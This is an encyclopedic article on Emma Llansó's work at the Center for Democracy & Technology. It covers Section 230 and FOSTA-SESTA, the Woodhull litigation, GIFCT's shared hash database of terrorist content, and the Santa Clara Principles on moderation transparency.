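# Emma Llansó's career in free-expression policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology

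## Education, posts at CDT and present position

Emma Llansó is an American lawyer who worked at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights nonprofit, from 2009 until about November 2023. For about the last six of those years, possibly longer, she directed its Free Expression Project, the team that works on law and policy affecting online speech. Over the same period, the large platforms came to rely on software to find and remove users' posts, and much of her work concerned how that software affects lawful speech. As a lawyer, she asked who had ordered a removal and whether the person who wrote the post could appeal.

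CDT was founded in 1994 and has offices in Washington and Brussels. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes the organisation as shaping technology policy, governance and design "with a focus on equity and democratic values". In practice, it argues with legislatures, courts and companies about rules for the internet, and much of the argument depends on a few legal ideas.

### Content moderation and Section 230

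Content moderation is the set of rules and processes an online service uses to remove, restrict or label what users post. People or software can do this. Intermediary liability is the service's legal responsibility for what its users post.

Suppose someone writes on a neighbourhood forum that a local builder takes deposits and never does the work. The builder says this is false and wants to sue for defamation. The writer may be anonymous or have no money, so the builder also sues the forum. If the law treats the forum like a newspaper that printed the accusation, the forum's owner has to defend a statement she did not write and cannot check. Her cheapest option is to delete any post that draws a complaint, including true ones.

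Section 230, part of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, blocks most suits of that kind. The builder can still sue the writer, but a court may not treat the forum as the publisher of the writer's words. The law also protects moderation in good faith, so a writer who sues the owner for removing the post will generally lose. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply to the forum, among other exceptions. In an early appeals case, *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Kenneth Zeran sued the company over anonymous posts that falsely linked him to offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing, and lost. The decision set the broad reading of Section 230 that courts have mostly followed since. Samir Jain, who helped litigate the case and later became CDT's vice president of policy, credits it in his conference biography with establishing that Section 230 generally shields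 online services from liability for what third parties post.

A service that fears liability for every post, or political pressure over a whole category of posts, cannot afford to hire enough people to read everything, so it buys or builds software. The software makes mistakes, and services that buy the same software get the same mistakes. Gabriel Nicholas of CDT told *Wired* that with prepackaged AI moderation models, "if there's an error, that error will proliferate everywhere," a remark that CDT's *November Newsletter* reprinted in 2023.

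### From Yale to CDT

Llansó earned a BA in anthropology at the University of Delaware and a JD at Yale Law School, and she is a member of the New York State Bar. An older biography from the Family Online Safety Institute and a later one from the Woodhull Foundation, a sexual-freedom advocacy group, both titled *Emma Llansó*, give these facts in the same form. Neither includes a year for either degree.

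She joined CDT in 2009 as its Bruce J. Ennis First Amendment Fellow. Ennis was the lawyer who argued in the Supreme Court against the Communications Decency Act's bans on "indecent" material online. The Court struck down the bans in 1997, but Section 230, which is part of the same act, survived. Congress had passed the bans to protect children. Llansó's fellowship project addressed the same conflict between child protection and free speech, through legal and policy advocacy for the First Amendment rights of minors in the United States. American courts recognise that minors have such rights, though narrower ones than adults have. A law that keeps sixteen-year-olds away from some category of website therefore restricts the First Amendment rights of both the people who publish there and the teenagers who want to read it.

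This was a fairly traditional start for a free-speech lawyer, since the opponent was a government passing a statute. She continued to work on child safety for most of her time at CDT, but the opponent became harder to identify.

### The directorship

No dated announcement of Llansó's promotion to director has been found, but other people's dates narrow it to a period of under four years. Kevin Bankston, previously a senior staff attorney at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, joined CDT in February 2012 as senior counsel and director of the Free Expression Project, according to *Kevin Bankston*, a biography from the Washington technology think tank ITIF. He spent two years in the job before moving to the think tank New America, according to New America's *Kevin Bankston*, and a biography for the Canadian conference Cyber Dialogue also gives two years, which puts his departure around early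 2014.

The earliest dated page that names Llansó as director is a WashingTech Podcast episode listing of 28 November 2017, which included a reference to her article against SESTA, a bill to narrow Section 230. She therefore took over the project between early 2014 and late 2017. Bankston is the last director on record before her, and she may well have followed him directly, but none of these biographies confirms this, and an interim director would fit the dates just as well. *Law, Borders, and Speech*, from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, also lists her as director among the speakers at a conference, but the list is undated.

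Llansó's title stayed the same after 2017. A 2019 speaker page on the Stand Together Trust's event site lists her as director, and she held the post when she briefed journalists on election security in September 2022, according to the National Press Foundation. A 2022 speaker page on the same Stand Together site gives her title as "Deputy Director", but the biography below it begins by calling her the director. The discrepancy looks like a form-filling error. The project did have a deputy director, Caitlin Vogus, whose title appears in FOSI's undated *Caitlin Vogus*, and nothing else suggests that Llansó ever moved to a lower position.

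As director, she led CDT's legislative advocacy on speech and its work on amicus briefs, in which an organization that is not a party to a lawsuit gives the court its view of the case. She also worked directly with companies that host users' posts. Her later biographies describe the aim of that work as "meaningful transparency, appeals, and remedy procedures", which means telling users that a post has been removed and why, and restoring it if the removal was wrong. According to the National Press Foundation, she was also deeply involved in developing the Santa Clara Principles, 2018 standards under which companies should publish figures on removals, notify the users affected and offer them an appeal.

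CDT's job advertisement *Deputy Director, Free Expression Project* describes the team's practical work. It is undated but mentions generative AI, so it probably comes from 2023 or later. The deputy would set goals with the director, carry out the advocacy plan on particular topics, write everything from blog posts to amicus briefs, coordinate meetings of CDT's Free Speech Working Group and deal directly with technology companies. The work involved Congress, federal agencies and courts, and European institutions. CDT asked applicants for expertise in at least one field from a list that included First Amendment law and "automated content analysis/filtering", so a candidate could apparently qualify with expertise in filtering alone.

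### How the subjects changed

Llansó's own biographies record a similar shift. In the older FOSI version, her goal was to win online expression "the highest level of protection under the First Amendment", and her work with companies went together with promoting user-empowerment tools and other alternatives to government regulation. The subjects were:

- online child safety and children's privacy
- human trafficking
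- privacy and online reputation
- counter-terrorism and "radicalizing" content
- online harassment

Machine learning does not come up. The November 2017 podcast listing reuses this text, and the 2019 speaker page still opens with it, so the older version circulated for at least about a year.

An intermediate version, ITIF's *Emma Llansó*, adds disinformation to her subjects and the European Union to the places where she did legislative and amicus work. By September 2022, when the National Press Foundation used it, the text had changed further. It now listed as a particular focus "the capabilities and limitations of machine learning techniques" and other automation, both in content moderation and in the analysis of online speech. Terrorist propaganda had replaced "radicalizing" content. In the description of her goals, "fundamental rights to freedom of expression", a phrase that suits both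 EU and US policy work, had replaced the First Amendment. The Woodhull version also adds voluntary arrangements between companies, "co-regulatory" arrangements that involve governments, and the effects of both on what people can read and say.

The later biographies repeat one another almost word for word, so they are closer to a single source, presumably CDT, than to several independent ones. They also lagged behind Llansó's work. She had already co-written CDT research on automated content analysis in 2017, while event organisers were still receiving the older text. The rewritten biography therefore shows when CDT began to present automation as part of her work, which was after she had become interested in it.

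Still, the direction of the change is clear enough, and it makes sense given the law. The First Amendment restricts the US government, so it gives a user no claim against a private company whose classifier (a model trained on labelled examples to predict whether a post is, say, hate speech) has removed a lawful post by mistake. Section 230 also protects the company's good-faith removals. A lawyer who wants to help that user has to try to change the company's procedures or whatever pressure led it to install the classifier.

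### Teaching at Georgetown

Llansó has also taught at Georgetown University. Georgetown Law lists her as an adjunct professor of law with a course called "Generative AI and the Future of Free Speech & Copyright Law", a one-week intensive that the school calls a Week One course. She has also taught "Free Expression and the Global Internet" in the university's master's programme in Communication, Culture, and Technology. *Emma Llanso*, a biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology-policy centre at the University of Colorado, confirms the post in the master's programme.

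The law school's page shows how undated biographies can mislead about her career. It still lists her as director of the Free Expression Project and as a member of a Twitter safety council that the company dissolved in December 2022. The course on generative AI is probably not much older than that, so someone seems to have added it to an older text. The page is sound evidence that she taught these courses but poor evidence that she still teaches them.

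### Departure and present position

Pages that call Llansó the current director of CDT's Free Expression Project are out of date, as Kate Ruane has held the post since the autumn of 2023. CDT announced Ruane's arrival in its November newsletter. The archived copy has no year, but it covers the UK's AI Safety Summit and the White House's executive order on AI, both from that autumn. Ruane came from PEN America, the writers' organisation, where she ran the US free-expression programmes. Before that she led US policy at the Wikimedia Foundation, spent three years at the American Civil Liberties Union and worked for eleven as a legislative attorney at the Congressional Research Service, according to FOSI's *Kate Ruane*. She introduced herself as the project's director at a conference on 17 September 2024, according to the rough transcript of CDT's *Future of Speech Online* (2024), and Stand Together's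 *Kate Ruane*, a speaker page for a 2025 event, gives her the same title.

The only dated evidence of where Llansó went next is a staff interview in the same newsletter. Asked for her proudest moment so far, Ruane chose saying goodbye to Llansó "before she went to the NTIA" at Tech Prom, CDT's annual party, held on 2 November. Ruane recalled Llansó telling her that she felt very comfortable with Ruane as her successor.

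The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. According to NTIA's *Office of Policy Analysis and Development (OPAD)*, one of the agency's offices covers children's online safety, artificial intelligence and online platforms. Her background would have suited that office, but there is no evidence that she joined it rather than another.

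Ruane's remark is good but limited evidence. She was the incoming director, speaking within weeks of the handover, and CDT published her words in its own newsletter. But she made the remark in passing in a friendly interview, and she gave no job title or starting date. No NTIA document naming Llansó has surfaced, nor any dated record of a later post, so Llansó's position as of December 2026 is unknown.

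## Defending legal protection for websites that host speech

In August 2017 Senator Rob Portman introduced the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), which would let trafficking victims and state prosecutors take websites to court over what users advertised there. Its main target was Backpage, a classified-ads site that was then the largest online market for commercial sex. Few people wanted to defend Backpage, but Llansó opposed the bill because of how she expected it to affect other websites that let people post.

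Congress passed the legislation despite Llansó's opposition. The House approved a combined bill by 388 to 25, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported that day, and the Senate followed on 21 March 2018 by 97 to 2, according to the free-expression network IFEX (2018). The bill became law on 11 April 2018 as the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA.

### What the law changed

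FOSTA narrowed Section 230, which until then had blocked most state prosecutions as well as civil suits, and created a new federal crime.

| Action against a website | Before FOSTA | After FOSTA |
|---|---|---|
| Federal prosecution | Possible, including for sex trafficking | Also possible for running a site with intent to "promote or facilitate" prostitution |
| Civil suit by a trafficking victim | Usually blocked by Section 230 | Possible if the site's own conduct violates the federal sex-trafficking statute |
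| State prosecution | Usually blocked by Section 230 | Possible if the conduct violates the federal trafficking statute or the new offence |
| Civil suit by a state attorney general under the trafficking statute | Not available | Available against violators of the federal trafficking crime |

The law contains two different standards for a defendant's state of mind because Congress merged two bills. SESTA defined taking part in a trafficking venture as "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" the crime. The House bill added the new offence, which requires intent and carries up to ten years in prison, or twenty-five if operators promote the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregard the fact that their conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Sex trafficking means commercial sex involving a minor, or an adult subjected to force, fraud or coercion. The basic new offence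 covers prostitution without any of those elements, so it reaches further than the trafficking that prompted the bills.

### The argument against SESTA

Llansó argued against the bill in an article titled "SESTA Would Undermine Free Speech Online", which the WashingTech Tech Policy Podcast listed with her interview. The fullest statement of the argument that bears her name is the R Street Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), a briefing that lists Llansó and Sasha Moss of R Street, a free-market think tank, as contacts. It names no author, so the wording may not be hers, but CDT also signed two coalition letters that make the same case.

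A large host may receive millions of posts, and without legal protection each one could lead to a lawsuit. In a letter of 4 August 2017, which the ACLU (2017) published, CDT and six other groups told Senate leaders that hosts would "err on the side of caution" and take down whatever anyone flagged as possibly related to trafficking. Hosts would have the same incentive as a forum owner threatened with a defamation suit, and could also face criminal charges.

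SESTA also made a host's liability depend on what it knew. A moderator who reviews advertisements may give her employer the "actual knowledge" that a prosecutor or plaintiff needs, so the employer has a reason to stop reviewing them. This problem, called the "moderator's dilemma", existed in a similar form before Section 230. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court treated an online service as a distributor, liable only for material it knew about or had reason to know about. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, points out that this rule gave services an incentive to stay ignorant. R Street's briefing even predicted that SESTA could lead to more trafficking ads.

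Over-removal and wilful ignorance sound like opposite predictions. They can both be true of the same host, though, before and after a complaint arrives.

Suppose a volunteer runs a town forum with a page for small ads, and someone posts: "New in town. Massage, evenings, cash only." The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that advertisers may disguise commercial sex as massage and that "new in town" can be code for a young person. The ads rarely if ever show whether anyone is being coerced. The post could therefore come from a massage therapist new to the town, an adult selling sex by choice or a trafficker selling a child.

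Before SESTA, Section 230 let a volunteer who ran a page of ads read a suspicious one, question the poster, call the police or do nothing, with little risk of losing a civil suit. SESTA's critics feared that once she had read the ad, a plaintiff could claim she knew it promoted sex trafficking. Deleting it would be the safe choice, even if the poster was a legitimate massage therapist who would lose customers. She could also stop reading the ads or close the page.

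How realistic this was depends on what "knowingly" means. The think tank TechFreedom complained that the sponsors had offered several interpretations. It urged them to adopt the Justice Department's, which required knowledge of specific trafficking content. On that reading, the volunteer should win, because she knows only that there is a vague ad on her forum.

But she might have to hire a lawyer to win. In November 2017, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter to Senate Commerce Committee on Censorship Concerns with SESTA*, which CDT signed, warned that someone who disliked the speech on a platform could use the cost of a lawsuit to silence it. Llansó made a similar point to *The Verge* after the bill cleared the committee, and Jezebel's *The Senate's Anti-Sex Trafficking Bill Is a Disaster for Basically Everything* reprinted her remark: "Compliance is going to be difficult, especially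 for smaller platforms". Google and Facebook had by then come to support SESTA, and large companies like them can absorb compliance costs that would close a volunteer's forum.

### The case for the bill

Supporters could point to Backpage and its victims. According to Montellanos, in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, the company deleted words such as "teenage," "rape" and "little girl" from ads, which hid what the advertisers were selling, and then relied on Section 230 when investigators came. Fortune (2017) reported that families had spent six years trying to shut the site down through the courts and failed. At a Senate hearing in September 2017, Yvonne Ambrose described what had happened to her daughter, a trafficking victim, according to EFF's notes.

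Portman argued in a press release, quoted by Ifrah Law (2017), that courts had repeatedly let such sites off and "Congress must act". State and local prosecutors had the same complaint. Cy Vance, then Manhattan's district attorney, said in 2018 that his office convicted traffickers but "cannot pursue the websites that profited from the ads", The New Republic reported.

CDT and its allies replied that federal prosecutors could already charge such sites, and that Congress had made advertising sex trafficking a federal crime in 2015. This was true, and federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. But it was a much weaker answer for victims, who cannot order a prosecutor to bring a case. R Street said in its briefing that victims could already sue a site that "materially contributed" to an ad's illegality, for instance by writing it, but in practice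 courts had dismissed the suits against classified-ad publishers. The Register's *At last, sex trafficking brought to an end with US House vote* (2018) criticized EFF and CDT over this, arguing that protecting Section 230 no matter the consequences had become an ideology.

Supporters also said the bill was narrow, since a site had to assist trafficking knowingly and state prosecutors could enforce only laws that matched the federal ones. The first draft covered "knowing conduct" that assisted trafficking. Goldman recounts in *Manager's Amendment for SESTA Slightly Improves a Still-Terrible Bill* that opponents objected because an online service always knows its own conduct. The Senate sponsors changed the phrase to "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating a violation", which was a real concession but left "facilitating" undefined.

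R Street's briefing acknowledged that the House bill's test of criminal intent would avoid the moderator's dilemma, because a host does not acquire a criminal purpose by reading its users' posts. But the briefing objected that the bill covered all prostitution-related material and so might lead hosts to remove health information or advocacy for sex workers' rights. The final law kept the intent test for the new offence but added SESTA's knowledge test for trafficking claims, which brought the dilemma back.

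### What happened after 2018

Prosecutors hardly used the new offence at first. GAO found one case under it, filed in June 2020. Between 2014 and 2020 the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled platforms in the commercial sex market, mostly under other statutes. Officials told GAO that those statutes worked and the new one was still new. By March 2021 no court had ordered restitution for the aggravated form of the offence, and a court had dismissed the only suit for damages under the same section.

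These figures are official but old, and GAO's Gretta Goodwin told Filter that it might be premature to conclude from them that the law was of little use. GAO counted damages claims under the new offence, but not suits under the older trafficking statute, which FOSTA had opened the way to by amending Section 230. That amendment was the change victims had asked for most, and they went on to sue Twitter, Reddit, Craigslist and others. Courts at first disagreed about whether a plaintiff had to show that a site actually knew of the trafficking or only that it should have known. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required actual knowledge.

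In a later case, victims sued Salesforce, a vendor rather than a website, for selling business software to Backpage. In December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, let their claims proceed. In *The Fifth Circuit's Campaign to Undermine Section 230 Is Making Progress*, Goldman (2024) objects that a vendor is three steps removed from the victim and knows very little about her.

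The evidence for over-removal is good. Two days after Congress passed FOSTA, Craigslist closed its personals section, including the non-sexual categories, citing the law. It also removed its "therapeutic services" section, where Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist, had advertised. He says he lost a substantial number of clients. Other sites followed, many blaming the law's broad prohibitions and severe penalties. But the best-documented case involves a large, well-known site, and there is much less evidence that lawsuits bankrupted small forums, as had been predicted.

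Some other examples are weaker. CDT's September 2022 amicus brief cites coverage of Tumblr's 2018 ban on adult content, but Apple had removed Tumblr from its app store over child sexual abuse images shortly before the ban, and that removal is at least as plausible a cause.

There is less evidence for the prediction that hosts would stop looking for trafficking. A company that decides not to read its users' posts has no reason to announce the decision, so the lack of clear examples proves little either way. The prediction of more trafficking ads is also hard to test. GAO found that many operators moved their platforms overseas and that the market split among more sites, which made evidence harder to gather. But Backpage closed in the same week that FOSTA became law, and OCCRP's *Online Sex Trafficking Market Has Evolved Since 2018, GAO Report Reveals* notes that nobody can say which event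 caused the change. The same problem affects the claim that FOSTA endangered sex workers by closing the sites they used. Brookings cites studies suggesting that the law probably increased the risk by pushing some people into street work.

Some supporters of FOSTA-SESTA are disappointed with it too. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA*, written seven years after the vote, concedes that the law has not achieved its goals. Contrary to Llansó's side, it concludes that Congress should cut Section 230 back further.

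### Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States

In June 2018 the Woodhull Freedom Foundation challenged FOSTA in federal court in Washington. Koszyk, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive and Alex Andrews joined the suit. Andrews had founded Rate That Rescue, a site where sex workers warn one another about violence. Woodhull said it had censored its own publications because of the law.

The trial court dismissed the case that year, ruling that none of the plaintiffs had standing, meaning an injury that entitled them to sue. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision on 24 January 2020 in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States*, reasoning that Craigslist had removed Koszyk's ads because of FOSTA and that Andrews's site arguably fell within the new offence. The judges noted that "facilitate" could mean making prostitution easier in any way, or only aiding and abetting a crime. CDT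 had complained about the same ambiguity in 2017.

On 29 March 2022 the trial court chose the narrower meaning and upheld the law. The appeals court affirmed on 7 July 2023. In *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States*, Judge Patricia Millett (2023) wrote that the new offence requires intent to aid or abet another person's prostitution. It does not cover general advocacy about prostitution, safety advice for sex workers or the archiving of old web pages. She also held that the First Amendment had never required Congress to grant Section 230's immunity for speech that violates federal criminal law.

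The plaintiffs lost, but the court narrowly defined "facilitate", which Congress had left undefined. EFF, whose lawyers helped represent the plaintiffs, called the narrowing a significant improvement that still left online services uncertain. Under this reading, the volunteer with the massage ad has little to fear from the new offence because she doesn't intend to aid anyone's prostitution. CDT had argued in its 2022 brief that a narrow reading would not cure the chilling effect. Craigslist's conduct gives that argument some support, because it closed its personals within two days, years before any appeals court had interpreted the law.

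CDT filed briefs supporting Woodhull in both appeals, in February 2019 and September 2022. Llansó led CDT's amicus work in this period, but lawyers from Wilson Sonsini signed the briefs. The second cites a paper she wrote with Dhanaraj Thakur on the limits of automated analysis. The Woodhull Foundation's biography of her lists no position there, so the documented connection is a shared cause and CDT's support in court.

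### The 2020 executive order

The next threat to Section 230 was an executive order on "preventing online censorship", which President Trump signed on 28 May 2020, two days after Twitter attached fact-checking labels to two of his tweets about postal voting. The order directed federal agencies to seek a narrower reading of Section 230 and to review their advertising spending on platforms. It assigned part of this work to the NTIA, the agency Llansó reportedly joined in 2023.

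CDT sued on 2 June, alleging retaliation. It argued that Twitter's label was Twitter's own speech and that the First Amendment forbids the government to punish a private speaker for criticising the president. It also argued that the threat of punishment would discourage other services from correcting falsehoods about voting. Llansó directed the CDT team responsible for the subject, but her personal role in the lawsuit is undocumented.

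Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed the case on 11 December 2020 without deciding whether the order was retaliatory. The order gave instructions only to government officials, so in his view CDT had no injury of its own and could not sue. President Biden revoked the order on 14 May 2021.

Section 230 remains in force in 2026 and includes FOSTA's exceptions. The D.C. Circuit's narrow reading of "facilitate" binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., and courts elsewhere may adopt a broader one.

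## Shared takedown databases and her advisory roles

On 5 December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, which would let each company find copies of material that another had removed. Llansó objected the next day. This was eight months before SESTA, and she would later defend these companies' legal protection.

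The four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. GIFCT later became an independent nonprofit and now runs the database.

### How hash matching works

An armed group might film its fighters shooting prisoners and post the video with an appeal for recruits. A broadcaster might post the same footage in its news coverage, with its logo in one corner. A human-rights group might also upload it because the gunmen's faces are visible and a prosecutor may need to identify them.

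1. Company A finds the recruitment post and decides that it breaks the company's rules on terrorist content.
2. Company A's software computes a hash, a number derived from the video file. Nobody can rebuild the video from the number.
3. If the video fits GIFCT's inclusion rules, Company A adds the hash to the database with labels describing the content. The video and the user's details stay with Company A.
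4. When someone uploads a video to Company B, its software computes a hash and looks for a match in the database.
5. If it finds one, Company B decides under its own rules what to do, and may ask a person to look first.

According to GIFCT, the database accepts two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, so the broadcaster's logo would prevent a match. Perceptual hashes are similar when the files look similar, so they can catch propaganda that was re-edited to avoid detection, but they can also catch the broadcaster's version. Neither kind records the caption, the account or the reason for posting. All three posts can therefore reach step 5 as matches to the same entry, and the outcome depends on how carefully Company B reviews them.

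### Llansó's objections

Llansó made the case most fully in *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent*, which CDT published in 2016 and the research network VOX-Pol reposted under her byline. She accepted that the companies did not plan to remove matches automatically and called this "an important distinction", but she doubted that they would make much use of the discretion they had kept.

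A reviewer at Company B who wants to leave the news report online must justify hosting something that a competitor has classed as extreme terrorist material, while nobody will ask her to justify deleting it. Small companies may have no reviewers, so Llansó expected them to block every match. She saw only a "razor thin" chance that the database would become anything but a list of material banned on every participating service.

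Llansó seems to have been right about what some small companies wanted. Just Security's *GIFCT Possibly the Most Important Acronym You've Never Heard Of* reports that one of them said at a 2019 event that it wanted a plug-and-play list of hashes because it could not moderate content itself. But this is only one company, and GIFCT's figures on the database do not include how many matches members remove without review.

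Llansó also expected governments to use the database. Some police forces have units that report posts to companies as breaches of the companies' own rules. If one company accepts such a report and adds the video's hash to the database, another may also remove the video, even though the police never contacted the second company and no court has ruled on the video. Llansó asked the companies to refuse any hash from someone acting for a government and to announce any government attempt to add one.

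Governments pressured the companies from the start. According to the Cato Institute, the companies announced the database a day before the European Commission published a report sharply criticising how they had carried out an agreement on hate speech. Llansó recounted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Knowledge Sharing Shouldn't Be A Backdoor To Cross-Platform Censorship* (2020) that early drafts of the EU's later regulation on terrorist content would have required "proactive measures" from online services and cited the database as an example. Governments therefore tried to build on the database, but the drafting history does not show that they influenced which videos went into it.

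Third, she objected that outsiders could not check the list. Researchers cannot tell what a video shows from its hash, so even with the whole database they could not tell whether it included hashes of news footage. She asked for independent reviewers to assess the underlying material periodically. She also wanted companies to wait before submitting a hash so that the user could appeal first.

This database was modeled on databases of child sexual abuse images, which raise the same problem of secrecy. But publishing those images is illegal in any context, as the CDT post points out, while much of the terrorist material would be lawful speech in the United States.

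Llansó returned to the subject in *WIRED* in 2019 and in the Techdirt article of August 2020. In 2016 she had urged the companies to reconsider the whole project, but by 2020 she saw "many potential upsides" to sharing tools and knowledge, and her main worry was that small sites would copy the large ones. She argued that if shared technology came with a built-in definition of acceptable speech, sites would have less room to experiment with approaches like Reddit's volunteer moderators, Wikipedia's reliance on its editors, or the juries of viewers that the video service Periscope used.

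### The companies' answer

The companies' main argument was speed. Abdollah (2016), in *Tech companies move to target terrorist propaganda online*, reported that they wanted to identify the worst propaganda more quickly and stop it spreading. The gunman who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019 streamed the attack live, which gave the companies a powerful example. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) lists 90,772 hashes labelled for that attack in the database at the end of 2025, and 119,764 for a 2022 killing in Udaipur, India. Even if each file accounts for several hashes, no small team could find that many versions by hand.

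Llansó's own figures support the argument about small services. In 2020, YouTube had 10,000 moderators and Facebook had 15,000, while some sites with millions of posts had ten moderators, five or even one.

The companies also stressed that each would decide for itself what to remove. In their announcement, quoted in Reason (2016), they promised that "matching content will not be automatically removed", and GIFCT still describes the system that way. This answers the charge that the database itself censors anything, but it does much less to answer Llansó's point about incentives, since a company with one moderator may not have time to review every match.

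Digital-rights groups have since moved somewhat closer to the companies' position. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings together companies, human-rights groups and academics, discussed the question in October 2025. GNI's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) lists several of the dangers Llansó had named nine years earlier, including expanding scope, weak review at small platforms and government pressure. But one participant thought the human-rights risks of not using such tools were probably larger, particularly for children.

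### The database in 2025

At the end of 2025, the database contained about 2.4 million hashes of roughly 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. In 2022, it contained 2.1 million hashes of 370,000 items, according to GIFCT. The forum had grown to 39 members, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic, although X, formerly Twitter, left in 2025. Members do not have to use the database, and GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that use it or are preparing to.

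The original rules covered images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 GIFCT added attackers' recordings of their own violence, and after a 2021 review it added manifestos and branded propaganda documents. Llansó had warned of this kind of expansion. But critics had also complained that the database concentrated on Islamist groups, which GIFCT could hardly correct without widening the rules.

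About 92 per cent of the hashes have a label for the type of behaviour, and about three-quarters of those labels are "glorification of terrorist acts". Imminent, credible threats account for about 2 per cent. Whether a video glorifies an act often depends on who posts it and what they write beside it, and the hash includes neither.

GIFCT has adopted some of what Llansó asked for in 2016:

| Request in 2016 | Position at the end of 2025 |
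|---|---|
| A clear, published and very strict rule for inclusion | GIFCT publishes its rules, but has widened them |
| A way to challenge another company's hash | Members can record disagreement; about 2% of hashes have any feedback |
| Regular public reports | Annual since 2019 |
| No hashes from governments | Governments have no access, but GIFCT does not report how many hashes began with a government complaint |
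| Independent assessment of the underlying material | Outside researchers reviewed the rules and members' use of the database in 2024; there is no public audit of the videos and images |
| A delay to allow an appeal | No delay in the published procedure |

Most of the feedback agrees with the labels, but 98 per cent of the hashes have no feedback, so this agreement offers little reassurance about the database as a whole. A full audit would be hard now because GIFCT keeps no copies of the original files, and members delete theirs when their retention periods end (GIFCT, 2025). A member may then withdraw the hash, but if it doesn't, nobody can check whether the entry was a mistake.

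### The Santa Clara Principles

The broadcaster whose report has disappeared needs to know why, and needs someone to ask for it back. The Santa Clara Principles, the 2018 standards that Llansó helped a coalition of organisations, advocates and academics to develop, cover both needs. Her biographies do not specify which parts she wrote. The revised Santa Clara Principles spell out what companies should provide:

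- **Numbers:** how many posts and accounts the company acted against, how many users appealed and how many of them succeeded.
- **Notice:** which post broke which rule, how the company found it and whether a government was involved.
- **Appeal:** review by a person who took no part in the first decision and knows the language and context, with reasons for the result.

The coalition published the revision in December 2021, with CDT among its fourteen named authors. It extended the principles to advertising (Ranking Digital Rights, 2021) and to measures short of removal, such as showing a post to fewer people. Under the revision, companies should also disclose whether they take part in hash-sharing databases and how they respond to matches. This partly addresses Llansó's 2016 complaint that users would not know whether a shared hash had led to a removal.

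However, even if the broadcaster wins its appeal at Company B, the hash stays in the database, so the same report can match again at Company C. The principles do not require Company B to record its disagreement, and Company A may keep the hash even if Company B does.

Twelve large companies, including Apple, Facebook, Google, Reddit and Twitter, endorsed the principles between 2018 and the revision. The coalition acknowledges that "very few companies have fully met the demands". It also reports that many of the largest companies now publish more and offer better procedures than in 2018, but new laws and public criticism were also pushing them to make these changes.

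In December 2021 CDT also published *Making Transparency Meaningful*, a framework for policymakers that Llansó wrote with her colleague Caitlin Vogus. Legislators were proposing transparency rules without always specifying what companies should reveal, or to whom. According to CDT, the framework separates kinds of disclosure, such as statistical reports and notices to individual users, and sets out the benefits and tradeoffs of each. One section, recommended in a notice on the AoIR mailing list for internet researchers, covers researchers' access to company data. These distinctions matter to the broadcaster because it could not learn what had happened to its own videos from an annual total of removals.

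### Advisory seats

Llansó sat on at least seven boards, networks and councils while at CDT. Most of the evidence comes from undated biographies. In the fullest, from the International Institute of Communications, she "has served" on GNI's board and still represents CDT on Twitter's council. She was on the GNI board in August 2020 and Twitter dissolved the council in December 2022, so the biography was probably written between those dates.

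| Body | Its task | Whose seat | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom Online Coalition, working group on privacy and transparency | Develop good practice for reporting government demands to internet companies | Llansó's | Older biography, in use by November 2017 |
| Freedom Online Coalition Advisory Network | Advise the coalition's member governments on human rights online | Llansó's | August 2020 |
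| GNI board | Govern GNI, which promotes privacy and free expression in the technology sector | Llansó's | August 2020; later "has served" |
| Christchurch Call Advisory Network | Advise governments and companies on carrying out the Call | Llansó's | Between August 2020 and December 2022 |
| Twitter Trust & Safety Council | Advise the company | CDT's | Ended December 2022 |
| Twitch Safety Advisory Council | Advise the company | CDT's | Between August 2020 and December 2022 |
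| Spotify Safety Advisory Council | Advise the company | CDT's | June 2022 |

The biographies describe Llansó as a member of the first four bodies and as CDT's representative at Twitter and Twitch. Spotify's *Meet the Council Members* lists CDT as a partner organisation "represented by Emma Llansó". None of these sources suggests that the company councils could overrule a decision to remove or keep a post. Members of the GNI board, by contrast, helped to run the organisation.

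New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in May 2019, two months after the mosque attack. It is a set of voluntary commitments by governments and companies to act against terrorist content online. Gillespie (2019), in *To Fight 'Extremism,' Journalists Are Praising Online Censorship*, put the word "voluntarily" in quotation marks. Llansó had likewise questioned in 2016 whether the hash database was really voluntary, but she still joined the network advising on the Call.

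In mid-2020 GIFCT was recruiting an advisory committee that would include government officials. CDT refused the invitation to apply, as did more than a dozen other groups, among them Human Rights Watch and the Syrian Archive. In a letter to GIFCT's four founding companies, published by APC, an international network of digital-rights groups, they wrote that civil society's participation would be "window-dressing" unless GIFCT changed course. They feared that officials would dominate the committee and that some members might face reprisals from governments represented on it. They asked for an independent human-rights assessment, an outside audit of the database and more public information.

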